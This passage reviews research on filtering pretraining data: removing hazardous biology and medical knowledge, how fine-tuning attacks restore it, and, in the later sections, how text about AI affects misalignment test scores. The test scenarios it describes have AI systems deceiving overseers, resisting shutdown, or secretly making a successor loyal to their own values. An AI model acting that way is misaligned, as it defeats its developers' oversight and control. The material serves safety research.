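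Training two more models would settle this, one with a filter only in pretraining and one with a filter only in midtraining. Neither would need new pretraining, because the release includes checkpoints from the end of pretraining with and without filtering. A full training run took about 15,600 H100 GPU-hours, so a midtraining run of 50 billion tokens should take about 1,400. The run with different replacement text would take about the same. Other researchers have already used the unfiltered model as a baseline in work on text about AI systems.

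### Shortcuts in the biology test

A model can do well on WMDP-Bio with little knowledge of biology. Always choosing the longest option scores 46%, higher than either the strong-filter or the weak-filter model scored on the full test. Three larger language models scored between 50% and 55% when given the answer options without the questions. A lower score after filtering could therefore mean that the model had lost knowledge or become worse at guessing the answer from the options.

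O'Brien and colleagues dealt with this by testing on two subsets. For the multiple-choice version, they dropped the 405 questions that all three larger models answered correctly from the options alone, which left 868.

| Model | All 1,273 questions | 405 shortcut questions | 868 remaining questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.8% | 73.3% | 43.2% |
| Strong filter | 39.9% | 49.1% | 34.7% |
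| Weak filter | 41.2% | 56.8% | 33.9% |

(Scores for the same model differ slightly between the paper's tables. The unfiltered model scores 43.0%, 43.2% or 43.6% on the 868 questions.)

Filtering lowered accuracy most on the shortcut questions, by 24 points with the strong filter and 17 with the weak one. This may be because these questions also test knowledge. If the correct option is a true statement from a biology textbook and the other three are false, a model trained on the relevant biology can pick it out without seeing the question. Dropping such questions removes some evidence of knowledge along with the shortcuts, so the fall of 8 to 9 points on the remaining questions may understate the effect of filtering.

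The 868 questions still contain some shortcuts, because a question stayed in if even one of the three models got it wrong. The published totals imply that these models answered 27% to 34% of the 868 correctly from the options alone. A score of 34% or 35% on this subset may therefore reflect less knowledge than a comparison with the 25% chance level suggests, though a smaller model may be worse at using the options.

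The second subset is for the cloze version and keeps 1,076 questions. It leaves out 197 that make no sense without the options, such as those with "all of the above" as an answer. The model scores each answer separately, with a correction for length, so it can't compare the options with one another. All the filtered models scored close to 25% on this subset.

A cloze score at chance level is weaker evidence of ignorance than it seems, because models that know more also get low scores in this format. Gemma 3 4B, an open model from Google, scored 52% on the 868 multiple-choice questions, 9 points more than the unfiltered model, but both scored about 36% on the cloze version. A model may know a fact and still give a higher probability to a wrong answer with more familiar wording. The multiple-choice and cloze versions have different weaknesses, so it is useful that both show a large effect.

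Filtering might also have removed text that teaches a model how to answer multiple-choice questions. In an appendix, the researchers tested this by fine-tuning the unfiltered and weak-filter models on 98,764 multiple-choice documents from MMLU's training set, after applying the keyword filter to those documents. This two-by-two design varies filtering and practice with the format. The unfiltered model rose from 43.6% to 45.6% and the weak-filter model from 33.9% to 35.8%. The gap between them stayed at almost 10 points, so lack of practice with the format can't explain it. Both models had already seen many such questions in midtraining, where instruction data made up 17% of the mix.

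The experiment doesn't rule out shortcuts specific to biology. When the researchers directly manipulated the models' activations, the filtered models' multiple-choice scores rose surprisingly far but their cloze scores did not. The researchers suggest that the manipulation may have brought out general tricks for multiple-choice questions. If so, some of the variation in multiple-choice scores reflects test-taking skill.

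### Fine-tuning on the missing subject

Anyone can retrain a model whose weights are public, so the researchers also measured how well the filter's effect survived fine-tuning. They fine-tuned the models for up to 10,000 steps on about 305 million tokens of scientific papers on the filtered topics. Proxy knowledge rose in every model, but the filtered models stayed noticeably below the unfiltered one. O'Brien and colleagues define tamper resistance in this relative sense and don't expect filtering to withstand unlimited training on good data. Circuit breaking, the post-training method that also worked on the Safety Pretraining models, lost its effect after much less fine-tuning. Even fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text undid it, but the same fine-tuning didn't change the filtered models' scores.

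The results cover four fine-tuning runs per model, whose spread doesn't include the noise from pretraining.

A single collection of papers supplied the keyword terms, many of the classifier's training examples, the source material for the test questions and the text for fine-tuning. The fine-tuning is a demanding test because the papers are very close to the questions. The filter and the test questions also share one definition of hazardous knowledge, so a model could score at chance on these questions and still know related facts that the collection doesn't cover.

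The conference version of the paper tests more directly whether the removed documents contained the knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the weak-filter and unfiltered models on midtraining documents that the classifier scored as most likely to contain proxy knowledge. For the same number of tokens, these documents raised the scores less than the scientific papers did, especially on the cloze version.

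The experiment returned only about 0.3% of the missing text, so it doesn't show that the removed documents were unimportant. One pass through the selected documents was about 150 million tokens, while the weak filter removed roughly 45 billion if the removed documents were of average length. The researchers expect that the gap between the two kinds of text would shrink if someone fine-tuned a model on everything the filter had removed.

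### False biology text that raised the scores

O'Brien and colleagues tested whether adding false information would lower proxy knowledge further than removing true information alone. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the papers on the target topics in two ways. One version changed names, numbers and technical terms but still looked plausible to a non-expert. The other filled the papers with misplaced high-school-level cell biology, which made the text partly nonsensical. They added each version to the midtraining data of a model with the strong filter.

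On multiple-choice tests, the false documents made the models slightly slower to regain proxy knowledge during fine-tuning. On the other tests, they didn't improve on filtering alone and often raised the scores.

O'Brien and colleagues found this unexpected, since false text should not teach correct facts. They suggest that the documents familiarised the models with biological concepts, which made it easier for the models to use shortcuts in the tests. They also suspect that the models had no consistent set of false beliefs to learn, since each paper was rewritten separately and one paper's false claim about an organism might not match another's.

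The false documents changed the corpus's subject matter and style as well as its accuracy. They restored a subject that had been removed, and they were written in the style of a much stronger model. They also contained some true biology, because Claude was instructed to leave common knowledge unchanged in the plausible version. The higher scores could come from familiar vocabulary, from true statements left in the text, or from both.

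A suitable control would add the same amount of true but harmless biology, rewritten by the same model. If the scores rose by as much, the familiarity explanation would be more likely. Checking a sample of the false documents for true facts that survived the rewriting would test the other explanation without any training.

If biological vocabulary can raise a score without adding knowledge, removing it might also have lowered scores in the main experiment without removing knowledge. But the model with two-stage filtering throughout was trained on documents with plenty of biological vocabulary in both stages, and it still scored 35.3% and 25.7%, about the same as the strong-filter model. Loss of vocabulary therefore seems unlikely to explain most of the effect.

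### A 33% reduction and "no significant drop"

Anthropic ran a similar experiment on text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, reported in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained pairs of models from scratch, one on filtered data and one on unfiltered data. Unlike O'Brien and colleagues, they replaced the removed documents by drawing the filtered dataset from a larger initial pool, so that both datasets had the same number of documents. The extra documents came from the same pool as the rest and should resemble them on average, so this method is cleaner than repetition for a developer with enough text.

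Accuracy on WMDP questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, a difference of 2.9 percentage points. Chen and colleagues describe this as a 33% relative reduction, because they count only accuracy above the 25% expected from guessing:

(30.8 − 25) / (33.7 − 25) = 5.8 / 8.7 = 0.67

The filtered model's advantage over guessing was 33% smaller than the unfiltered model's. This is a reasonable measure, but it makes a small absolute change look large when the original score is close to chance. The researchers give an uncertainty of ±0.4 points for each score. If these are independent standard errors, the fall of 2.9 points is about five standard errors from zero, but the relative reduction could plausibly be anywhere from 22% to 44%. The relative reduction also depends on the score assumed for a model without the relevant knowledge. If such a model could get 28% from shortcuts, the reduction would be 51%.

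Relative reductions from different tests are therefore hard to compare. By the same formula, O'Brien and colleagues' strong filter reduced proxy knowledge by 42% on the multiple-choice test and by slightly more than 100% on the cloze version, because the cloze score fell just below chance.

The 33% may also be somewhat overstated, because Chen and colleagues compared three filters and several thresholds before choosing which result to highlight. One of the other filters, which added a second check by a prompted language model, slightly raised the score on harmful questions. Removing text about weapons shouldn't teach a model more about them, so this rise may be noise between training runs.

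The researchers report "no significant drop" at the chosen threshold on any of their tests of harmless capabilities, which covered prose, code, mathematics, natural science and general knowledge. The mathematics results were noisier, with filtering helping at some thresholds and hurting at others. A non-significant result doesn't rule out a loss too small for the test to detect, and the less precise the test, the larger that loss could be. If one of these tests had the same uncertainty of ±0.4 points per model, a drop would have to exceed about 1.1 points to be significant at the usual level. For a model scoring 33.7% on four-option questions, a loss of that size would be 13% of its accuracy above chance.

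To support the stronger claim that filtering causes almost no loss of capability, researchers would have to decide in advance how large a loss would matter, then show that the whole confidence interval lies below it. This matters most for the natural science questions, where Chen and colleagues found that an overly aggressive filter did most of its damage. The claim by O'Brien and colleagues that they observed no degradation in unrelated capabilities needs the same test. Their strong-filter model scored 1.7 points lower on MMLU than the unfiltered model, which they describe elsewhere as a slight regression. The unfiltered model's own MMLU score differs by 0.8 points between two tables in their paper, so a real loss of about a point would be hard to confirm or rule out without more training runs.

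## Filtering tokens instead of documents

A better word list would have spared some of the harmless text that O'Brien and colleagues removed, but even a perfect classifier discards some harmless text if it has to keep or remove whole documents. Document filtering therefore confounds the effect of removing a topic with the effect of removing the other text in those documents. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered individual tokens instead. Their models were too small to show dangerous abilities, so they tried to remove medical ability while keeping related abilities such as biology.

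### One mixed document

Suppose a news article about a school greenhouse has 1,000 tokens, of which 100 describe the symptoms and treatment of salmonella.

| Treatment of the article | Medical tokens learned from | Harmless tokens learned from | Medical tokens visible as context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep it | 100 | 900 | 100 |
| Remove it | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mask the loss on medical tokens | 0 | 900 | 100 |
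| Replace medical tokens with a placeholder | 0 | 900 | 0 |

With loss masking, the model reads the whole article, but its errors in predicting the medical tokens don't count:

L = −(1/M) Σ mₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Here xₜ is the token at position t, mₜ is 0 if that token is flagged and 1 otherwise, and M is the number of unflagged tokens. Every document stays in place, so the sequences are the same as in the unfiltered run and the experimenter doesn't have to repeat or replace any text.

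Masking also reduces the number of tokens the model learns from and, if the loss is an average, as in this formula, gives each remaining token slightly more weight. Masking an equal number of random harmless tokens would control for both. The medical passage still has some influence, because the model adjusts how it processes the passage when it learns to predict the harmless words that follow. Rathi and Radford's other variant, token removal, prevents this by replacing the passage with a placeholder, but it leaves gaps in the context.

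### Labelling the tokens

To label individual tokens, Rathi and Radford used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a model's activations into thousands of separate features. Theirs had been trained on Google's Gemma 2 9B. They had language models describe each feature and pick out the medical ones, and kept about 600. They labelled a token as medical if at least two of these features were four or more standard deviations above their average. They then extended the label to neighbouring tokens that activated any medical feature, so it covered the whole phrase "insert the catheter", not just the last word.

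Running a 9-billion-parameter model over the whole corpus would have taken too much compute, so the researchers used 8.2 million labelled tokens to train a linear probe on a pair of much smaller language models, one reading left to right and the other right to left. The probe needs context on both sides because a word like "virus" can belong to medicine or to computing. On web text it reached an F1 score of 0.894 (F1 combines precision and recall, with a maximum of 1).

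### Tokens against documents

Rathi and Radford compared token filtering with document filtering in models with 521 million parameters, using thresholds that removed between 3% and 50% of all tokens. At equal loss on medical text, the token-filtered models had lower loss on biology text, which means they lost less biology ability for the same reduction in medical ability.

The corpus statistics help explain this. The document classifier flagged 18% of documents, but only half of the tokens in them were medical. Of all documents, 37% were more than 10% medical, so at least 19% of documents had that much medical text and still passed the document filter.

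Comparing models at equal medical loss is fairer than comparing two filters at their default thresholds, but the labels also came from different sources, the autoencoder for tokens and Claude for documents. This was probably not the main cause of the difference in results, because a token classifier trained on Claude's document labels filtered only slightly worse than one trained on token labels.

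### The 7,000-fold slowdown

Rathi and Radford trained models with between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters. For the largest, they report that token removal caused a compute slowdown of more than 7,000 on medical text, against about 30 for document filtering. The slowdown is the inverse of the compute efficiency that Reflection used to compare datasets, here applied to medical loss:

slowdown = (compute used to train the filtered model) / (compute an unfiltered model needs to reach the same medical loss)

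To find the lower figure, they trained unfiltered models of each size and plotted medical loss against training compute, with both on logarithmic scales. A slowdown of 7,000 means the filtered model predicts medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute.

That unfiltered model appears to be smaller than any they trained. The number of training tokens grew in proportion to model size, so compute grew with the square of size, and the largest run used about 890 times as much compute as the smallest. One seven-thousandth of the largest run's compute is about an eighth of the smallest run's, which corresponds to a model of roughly 22 million parameters. The figure of 7,000 therefore depends on extending the line well below the smallest trained model, while the figure of 30 for document filtering falls within the trained range.

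Large slowdowns can also correspond to moderate differences in loss. If loss were proportional to compute raised to the power −0.05 (an invented exponent), a 7,000-fold slowdown would raise loss by 56% and a 30-fold slowdown would raise it by 19%.

Tests of medical knowledge support the result at the largest model size. After instruction tuning, the filtered models scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions, with no noticeable drop in scores on subjects outside biology and medicine. Even without filtering, smaller models did too poorly on the medical questions to show an effect of filtering, so the evidence for a trend across sizes comes from loss alone.

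### Model size as an interaction

The slowdown grew with model size for both kinds of filtering. If loss falls as C^−α without filtering and as C^−β with it, where C is compute and β is smaller than α, the slowdown grows in proportion to C^(1 − β/α). When β is half of α, a hundred times more compute makes the slowdown ten times larger. Because of this interaction between filtering and scale, an ablation on small models would understate the slowdown in a large one.

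Filtering can cause a larger slowdown in a bigger model and still leave it better at the removed subject than a smaller one. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, also found that the gap between filtered and unfiltered models widened with scale, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. They caution that the bigger filtered models were still better at the removed subject in absolute terms. With invented scores, filtering might lower a small model from 30% to 27% and a large one from 50% to 38%. The large model's drop is four times as large, but its filtered score is still higher than the small model's unfiltered score. A developer who wants to keep a model below a fixed level of dangerous ability needs to measure its absolute score.

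The trend with model size combines the effects of size and training length, because both teams gave larger models proportionally more text, about 20 tokens per parameter in the usual compute-optimal recipe. O'Brien and colleagues trained their models on about 80 tokens per parameter, so the trend may not apply directly to those models. Varying size and token budget separately would show which one matters.

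### Wrong labels and late filtering

Even the best token classifier disagreed with the autoencoder's labels on 11% of tokens. To see how much these errors matter, Rathi and Radford randomly flipped some of the classifier's decisions. Flipping a tenth of them raises the error rate to about 19%. Small increases in error made filtering much less effective, though the effect levelled off at high error rates.

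A poor classifier can still work if the developer sets it to flag far more text. This removes nearly all of the medical text along with much of the harmless text, and a large enough model can learn the harmless subjects from what remains. In the experiments, heavier filtering gave a better trade-off at larger model sizes but worse performance overall. Randomly flipped labels are also easier to handle than real classifier errors, which may all fall on the same obscure topic.

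They also tested late filtering in models of up to 521 million parameters by delaying the start of loss masking. Waiting until 40% of the way through training made filtering about ten times less effective, as measured by the slowdown. This suggests that filtering only the midtraining data would have done little in O'Brien and colleagues' experiment, although their midtraining mix had an unusually high share of scientific text.

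The delay changed the amount of medical text as well as the timing, because the model learned from all the medical tokens in the first 40% of training. To test timing alone, a researcher would unmask the same number of medical tokens in every model and vary only when they appear.

### Refusing questions about a missing subject

Models trained on cleaner text were worse at recognising toxicity, so filtering might also make it harder to teach a model when to refuse. Rathi and Radford fine-tuned their 1.8-billion-parameter chat models to refuse consumer health questions and answer ordinary requests, then tested them on new examples of both.

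The model trained with token removal refused health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more ordinary requests. The model trained with loss masking refused slightly fewer health questions than the unfiltered model. The model trained with document filtering refused ordinary requests almost as often as health questions. The researchers repeated only the refusal training, with three seeds.

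They suggest that a model can learn to refuse an unfamiliar subject by separating text like its training data from text unlike it. Toxic language is harder to separate because it uses ordinary words in a different way. In support of this, probes on the filtered models could tell medical from non-medical text but were poor at telling neurology from infectious disease. Such a model could probably learn to refuse all medical questions, but not to refuse only one branch of medicine.

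### Learning flagged text in removable parameters

In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) kept flagged text in training but confined what the model learned from it to parameters they could later delete. In each layer, they reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 hidden units for biology. Biology articles passed through the whole network but updated only the reserved parameters. They trained the network on a tenth of the other articles with the reserved parameters switched off, and on the rest normally. After training, they set the reserved parameters to zero.

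The models had 254 million parameters and were trained on English Wikipedia, where biology made up 3.7% of the tokens. For comparison, a weak filter removed only biology articles, while a strict filter also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and environmental science. Each result below is a compute penalty, which is how much less compute, in percent, an unfiltered model would need to reach the same loss.

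| Method | Biology | Related subjects | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Strict filter | 96% | 67% | −15% |
| Removable parameters | 99% | 38% | 5% |

A 99% penalty is a 100-fold slowdown, and a 95% penalty is a 20-fold slowdown. The model with removable parameters had processed every biology article, yet after those parameters were deleted, it predicted biology text slightly worse than models trained without those articles. Training on a text can therefore have little lasting effect if the weights that learned from it are removed.

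The filtered models improved on general knowledge (a negative penalty) because, like O'Brien and colleagues' models, they kept the full token budget and so trained more on other subjects. The weak filter's gain looks large for about 4% more general text, so the conversion from loss to compute may be imprecise.

The model with removable parameters and the strictly filtered model each took 92 million biology tokens of fine-tuning to match the unfiltered model's loss on biology. The weakly filtered model took 85 million, and the model treated with RMU, a method that tries to remove knowledge after pretraining, took only 13 million.

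Shilov and colleagues tested the effect of mislabelled text by trying to remove Spanish from a 64-million-parameter model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish. They left 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they deleted the parameters reserved for Spanish, the model performed about as well in Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, so the remaining parameters had learned the equivalent of less than 1% of the unlabelled text. The reserved parameters seem to have learned most of the unlabelled Spanish because they already handled Spanish. A filter using the same labels would have kept all 144 million tokens as ordinary training text.

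Leakage fell as models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters. But the larger models were also trained on more text, and the reserved part of the network stayed the same size, so it made up a smaller share of each larger model.

### Training against flagged text

*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) ranked documents by medical content and filtered out the top ones, which made up 20% of all tokens. After every 50 ordinary training steps, it took one step of gradient ascent on removed documents from the most medical 5%. These steps made the model worse at predicting that text and added about 2% to the training compute.

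They then fine-tuned each model on medical papers until it matched the unfiltered model's loss on such papers.

| Parameters | Document filtering | Token filtering | Document filtering and gradient ascent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 million tokens | 0.16 million | 0.39 million |
| 224 million | 0.12 million | 0.18 million | 0.47 million |
| 521 million | 0.12 million | 0.18 million | 1.58 million |
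| 1,030 million | 0.10 million | 0.23 million | 2.09 million |

At the largest size, gradient ascent multiplied the fine-tuning needed by about 20, while general loss was only 0.03 higher than with filtering alone. A developer who tested only the smallest model would have found a factor of three. The researchers used weaker gradient ascent and heavier token filtering at the largest size, so the last row reflects a change in settings as well as size, but the trend is already clear at 521 million parameters. They pretrained each model with a single seed.

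By this measure, document filtering alone did not become more robust with scale, even though the slowdown in Rathi and Radford's experiments grew. Whether filtering works better in larger models therefore depends on whether the test measures the model's knowledge after pretraining or how quickly it can learn what is missing. Even 2.09 million tokens is only 0.01% of the largest model's pretraining text, so an attacker could easily train on that many.

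The advantage of token filtering also varied between the two studies. In Rathi and Radford's largest models, undoing token removal took nearly nine times as much fine-tuning text as undoing document filtering, compared with about twice as much in Glarou and Jaggi's. The studies differed in model size, optimiser and classifier, any of which might explain the gap.

Glarou and Jaggi separated timing from quantity better than the delayed-masking test did, by keeping the number of gradient ascent steps fixed when they changed the starting point. At 521 million parameters, starting gradient ascent 60% of the way through pretraining raised the fine-tuning needed for relearning from 13.5 to 16 times that of filtering alone, but did more damage to biology. This is compatible with the finding that late masking left the model with more medical knowledge, because masking can only prevent learning that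 hasn't happened yet.

### What medicine cannot stand in for

Medicine makes up a substantial share of educational web text, and existing models already have hundreds of features for it. Knowledge useful for weapons is much rarer and may be harder to label. A few missed documents could also matter more, since average loss on medical papers is a poor measure of whether a model has learned one crucial procedure. Rathi and Radford acknowledge that larger models might learn dangerous abilities from a few missed examples, which would reverse the trend they found. Their classifier also detects medical content, so it may miss text that improves an ability without mentioning the subject.

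The medical experiments provide even less evidence about dispositions, such as a tendency to deceive or to comply with harmful requests. A classifier can flag a drug's name and dose, but a model may learn deception from the whole plot of a story in which a machine deceives its owner, rather than from particular tokens. Masking a few sentences could leave that plot intact, and removing the story would bring back the confounds of document filtering. Rathi and Radford expect their results to extend to text that might encourage misaligned behaviour, but they tested only the removal of knowledge.

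## Text about AI systems: filtering it and adding synthetic examples

A story in which a machine deceives its owner could teach a language model about deception in general, and also that machines deceive people. Web text contains many such stories, along with news, technical papers and essays on the dangers of AI. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether this text affects how a model behaves when the prompt describes it as an AI. They changed the data in two ways, by filtering out text about AI and by adding synthetic documents about it.

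A base model given a prompt that begins "You are an AI" predicts what an AI would do next. Tice and colleagues hypothesise that if most AI systems in the model's training text lie to people or resist shutdown, the most likely continuation may be to do the same. They call this self-fulfilling misalignment, where misalignment means acting against the intentions of the people responsible for the system. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* raises the same concern about today's AI agents, whose predictions about AI behaviour come from similar text.

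Post-training might not remove these expectations. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) describes a theory by Marks and colleagues in which a model learns many characters during pretraining, and post-training selects one of them as the assistant and refines it. On this theory, the pretraining text determines which characters are available.

### The models and the test

The models match those of O'Brien and colleagues in size and training length, with 6.9 billion parameters and 550 billion tokens of ordinary text. The midtraining text included a billion tokens of multiple-choice questions to familiarize the models with the test format. A complete run, including post-training, takes about 20,000 GPU-hours and costs about $35,000 at the researchers' estimate of $1.75 per GPU-hour.

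The main experiment compares four models. For the unfiltered model, the researchers reused a pretrained checkpoint from O'Brien and colleagues and added their own midtraining. For the filtered model, they used a word list to remove 9.30% of the pretraining data and 7.88% of the midtraining data, then replaced it with random draws from the remaining documents. As a result, about 46.5 billion tokens of the filtered model's pretraining text were repeats.

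The other two models trained on the unfiltered text plus synthetic documents, which made up about 1% of the tokens in both stages. One model's documents show AI systems choosing a misaligned action, and the other's show them choosing an aligned one.

The test has 4,174 questions, each with a short scenario and two possible actions. In one scenario, an AI is designing its successor and can make it either faithful to the developers' specification or secretly loyal to the AI's own values. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote 2,671 of the questions from blog posts, essays and podcasts on AI safety, and the other 1,503 from a textbook. For each question in the first group, language models wrote about 2,800 documents of each kind, in forms such as news articles, lectures and film summaries. The textbook questions have no matching documents and serve as a held-out set.

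The base models chose the misaligned action at the following rates.

| Model | Questions with matching documents | Held-out questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Filtered | 31% | 22% |
| Misaligned text added | 51% | 40% |
| Aligned text added | 9% | 6% |

These are averages over eight versions of the prompt, with the options in both orders. The standard errors in the paper are two points or less, but they cover only variation between prompts. Each model comes from a single training run.

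Guessing would give a misalignment score of 50%, so the unfiltered model, at 45%, chose the aligned action slightly more often than chance. A model that recognised the aligned action in 10% of the questions and guessed in the rest would also score 45%. One that recognised it in 38% would score 31%, the same as the filtered model. Some of the gap between the two models could therefore reflect how well they understood the scenarios. General skill at multiple-choice questions probably doesn't explain the gap, since both models scored 53% on MMLU after post-training.

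### Opposite documents as controls

The paper's headline result, a fall in misalignment from 45% to 9%, compares the unfiltered model with the model given aligned text. The two differ in more than how the AI systems in their training text behave. The model given aligned text trained on about 5.5 billion extra tokens, and its data contained far more prose by language models and far more discussion of oversight, deception and shutdown. The two models also came from different pretraining runs, with the documents in a different order.

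The model given misaligned text shares all these features. The researchers used the same scenarios, forms and instructions for both sets of documents and swapped only the action the AI took with the one it rejected. Every document had to explain why the AI chose one action and rejected the other. Comparing 51% with 9% therefore isolates the effect of the AI's choice much better than comparing 45% with 9%. The 42-point difference is far too large to be noise, if the standard error of 4.9 points implied by Chang and colleagues' safety test is a fair guide.

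The two sets may still differ in tone. The language models that wrote the documents had probably been through safety training, so they may have described misaligned actions with disapproval. If a document describes an AI deceiving its overseers and then warns about the danger, a model trained on it might partly learn not to deceive. That could explain why the misaligned text raised the rate by only 6 points while the aligned text lowered it by 36.

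Another possible explanation is that both kinds of document share an effect. Suppose that any synthetic text about these scenarios changes the misalignment rate by s points, and that the AI's choice adds c points if it is misaligned and subtracts c if it is aligned. The unrounded rates on the matched questions then give:

s + c = 50.8 − 44.7 = 6.1

s − c = 9.2 − 44.7 = −35.5

The solution is s = −14.7 and c = 20.8, or s = −16.6 and c = 17.1 for the held-out questions. On these assumptions, text about AI systems in difficult situations lowers misalignment by about 15 points regardless of how the systems behave, perhaps because it helps the model understand the scenarios.

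However, the effects of the two choices may not be equal and opposite, and the estimate of s includes any chance error in the unfiltered model's only run. Researchers could measure s directly by training a model on neutral documents, which would describe the same scenarios in the same forms but end before the AI chooses.

### What the held-out questions rule out

With thousands of documents about each matched question, a model could score well by remembering what the AI did in that scenario. The held-out questions make this an unlikely explanation for the effect of the aligned text, because the rate on them fell by 34 points, almost as much as on the matched questions. The misaligned text raised the rate by only half a point on the held-out questions, so its 6-point effect on the matched ones could be memorisation or noise. (It had a much larger effect on both sets when the researchers added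 it only near the end of training.)

The held-out questions contain new scenarios but are the same type of test. Claude wrote both sets in the same format, and a textbook on AI safety covers many of the same risks as blog posts on the subject. In many of the printed examples, the aligned action is to report something to human overseers or wait for their approval, while the misaligned action comes with a justification such as efficiency. A model trained on millions of documents in which AI systems defer to their overseers could learn to prefer the deferential answer without becoming better behaved in other ways.

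Other tests suggest the effect is fairly narrow. On TRAIT, a personality test by a different research group, the base model given aligned text scored lower on Machiavellianism and psychopathy than the unfiltered model and the one given misaligned text. The models differed little on the five standard personality traits, and post-training removed most of the differences on the negative traits. The researchers also fine-tuned all four models on harmful medical, financial and sports advice, which can make a model misaligned well beyond those subjects. All four became misaligned, and none of the pretraining mixes consistently protected against it.

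An experiment with fiction also raises doubts about the general form of the hypothesis. During the midtraining of filtered models, Tice and colleagues replaced the scenario documents with stories, including classic novels rewritten to give the characters a kind and loyal AI companion. The rewritten fiction worked much less well, even though it came to 881 million tokens, compared with about 500 million for the scenario documents.

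If models simply imitated the AI systems in their training text, these stories should have helped more. The researchers acknowledge that the scenario documents may have helped more than the stories mainly because they resemble the test. The stories also contain a lot of plot and scenery, and most involve lower stakes. Training on scenario documents about harmless household decisions would show whether the subject or the genre matters more.

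### What the word list removed

The synthetic documents show how text about AI can affect a model when researchers write it for that purpose. Only the filtered model gives evidence about the effect of the text about AI already on the web.

The word list flagged any document with a term such as "HAL 9000", "OpenAI" or "large language models". It also flagged documents that contained, anywhere in the text, both a word for an intelligent entity, such as "robot", and a negative word, such as "dangerous" or "kills". Tice and colleagues tuned the list to catch all 230 of their labelled examples of text about misaligned AI while flagging less than 10% of the data, and they accepted many false positives as a result.

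As a result, the flagged documents mainly cover science, software, biology and military or government topics. The filter removes any document containing the word "transformer", which can also refer to electrical equipment. One printed example is a podcast transcript in which the host advertises a course on networking and his guest then speculates about war with another intelligent species.

The fall from 45% to 31% is therefore the effect of removing this whole collection and repeating other text in its place. It can't be attributed specifically to the loss of negative portrayals, because the list also removed neutral and favourable text about AI. A random-deletion control would show how much of the fall came from losing and repeating text in general. A researcher could also have a language model sort the flagged documents into negative text about AI, other text about AI, and text about something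 else. Restoring one group at a time would show which groups mattered, but would require a new run for each.

The filter made the model look safer on one test but less safe on the personality test, where the filtered base model scored higher on negative traits than the unfiltered one, and closer to chance. Tice and colleagues suggest that the filtered model had a poor understanding of how an AI system should behave.

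### Filtering and aligned text together

A fifth model, reported in an appendix, was trained on the filtered text with the aligned documents added, completing a two-by-two design. The researchers added these documents to the filtered and unfiltered text in the same way, which avoids the problem of inconsistent substitutions.

| | Matched, no aligned text | Matched, aligned text | Held-out, no aligned text | Held-out, aligned text |
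|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Unfiltered** | 44.7% | 9.2% | 39.6% | 5.9% |
| **Filtered** | 30.9% | 4.2% | 21.7% | 4.0% |

On the matched questions, filtering lowered misalignment by 13.8 points without the aligned text and by 5.0 points with it, an interaction of +8.8 points. The main effects were −9.4 points for filtering and −31.1 points for the aligned text. On the held-out questions, filtering lowered misalignment by 17.9 points without the aligned text and by 1.9 points with it, an interaction of +16.0 points.

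The positive interactions mean that together the two changes lowered misalignment by less than the sum of their separate effects. Some shortfall was inevitable, because a misalignment rate can't fall below zero, and adding the separate effects would have put the fifth model at −4.6% on the matched questions and −12.0% on the held-out ones.

Relative reductions avoid this limit, and they change the conclusion for the matched questions. Filtering cut the rate on those questions by 31% without the aligned text and by 54% with it, so the two changes appear to reinforce each other. On the held-out questions, the reductions were 45% without the aligned text and 32% with it, so the changes still overlap. When rates are near zero, the sign of an interaction can depend on whether it is measured in percentage points or proportions. The estimates are also imprecise. At Chang and colleagues' noise level,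 an interaction has a standard error of 6.9 points, though rates close to zero probably vary less.

A developer can decide whether to filter without knowing the sign of the interaction. If the data already include the aligned documents, filtering lowers misalignment by 2 to 5 points. Tice and colleagues conclude that this reduction is too small to justify the work of filtering and the risk of losing useful text.

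### Reversal after post-training

The researchers post-trained every model the same way, first on 2.15 million example conversations and then with DPO on about 270,000 pairs of answers. They then repeated the test with several system prompts. The table gives the misalignment rates with a prompt that describes the model as a helpful, honest and harmless AI assistant.

| Model | Matched, base model | Matched, post-trained | Held-out, post-trained |
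|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 44.7% | 33.5% | 31.3% |
| Filtered | 30.9% | 27.7% | 23.1% |
| Misaligned text added | 50.8% | 20.9% | 14.5% |
| Aligned text added | 9.2% | 9.3% | 7.1% |
| Filtered, aligned text added | 4.2% | 7.3% | 5.9% |

After post-training, the model given aligned text still had a much lower rate than the unfiltered model. The model given misaligned text had the highest rate before post-training, but afterward its rate was also lower than the unfiltered model's, and even lower than the filtered model's. The models ranked in the same order on both sets of questions with all four versions of the system prompt, so the choice of prompt doesn't explain the ranking.

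Tice and colleagues suggest that a model exposed to more bad behaviour is easier to train out of it, as in the 4chan experiment. But the reversal seems to have begun earlier, since this model's misalignment rate fell sharply during the first 2,000 steps of midtraining, although the share of misaligned documents stayed the same. The researchers have no clear explanation for this. The reversal also didn't occur in models given the misaligned text only late in training. After post-training, those models were still more misaligned than the unfiltered model.

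The reversal limits how much of the aligned text's benefit can be credited to the good behaviour it describes. After post-training, the model given aligned text was 24 points better than the unfiltered model on the matched questions. The model given misaligned text was 13 points better, so about half of the gain also appeared with documents describing the opposite choice. The difference between the two synthetic sets shrank from 42 points in the base models to 12 on the matched questions and 7 on the held-out ones. With one run per model, a difference of 7 points could be due to chance.

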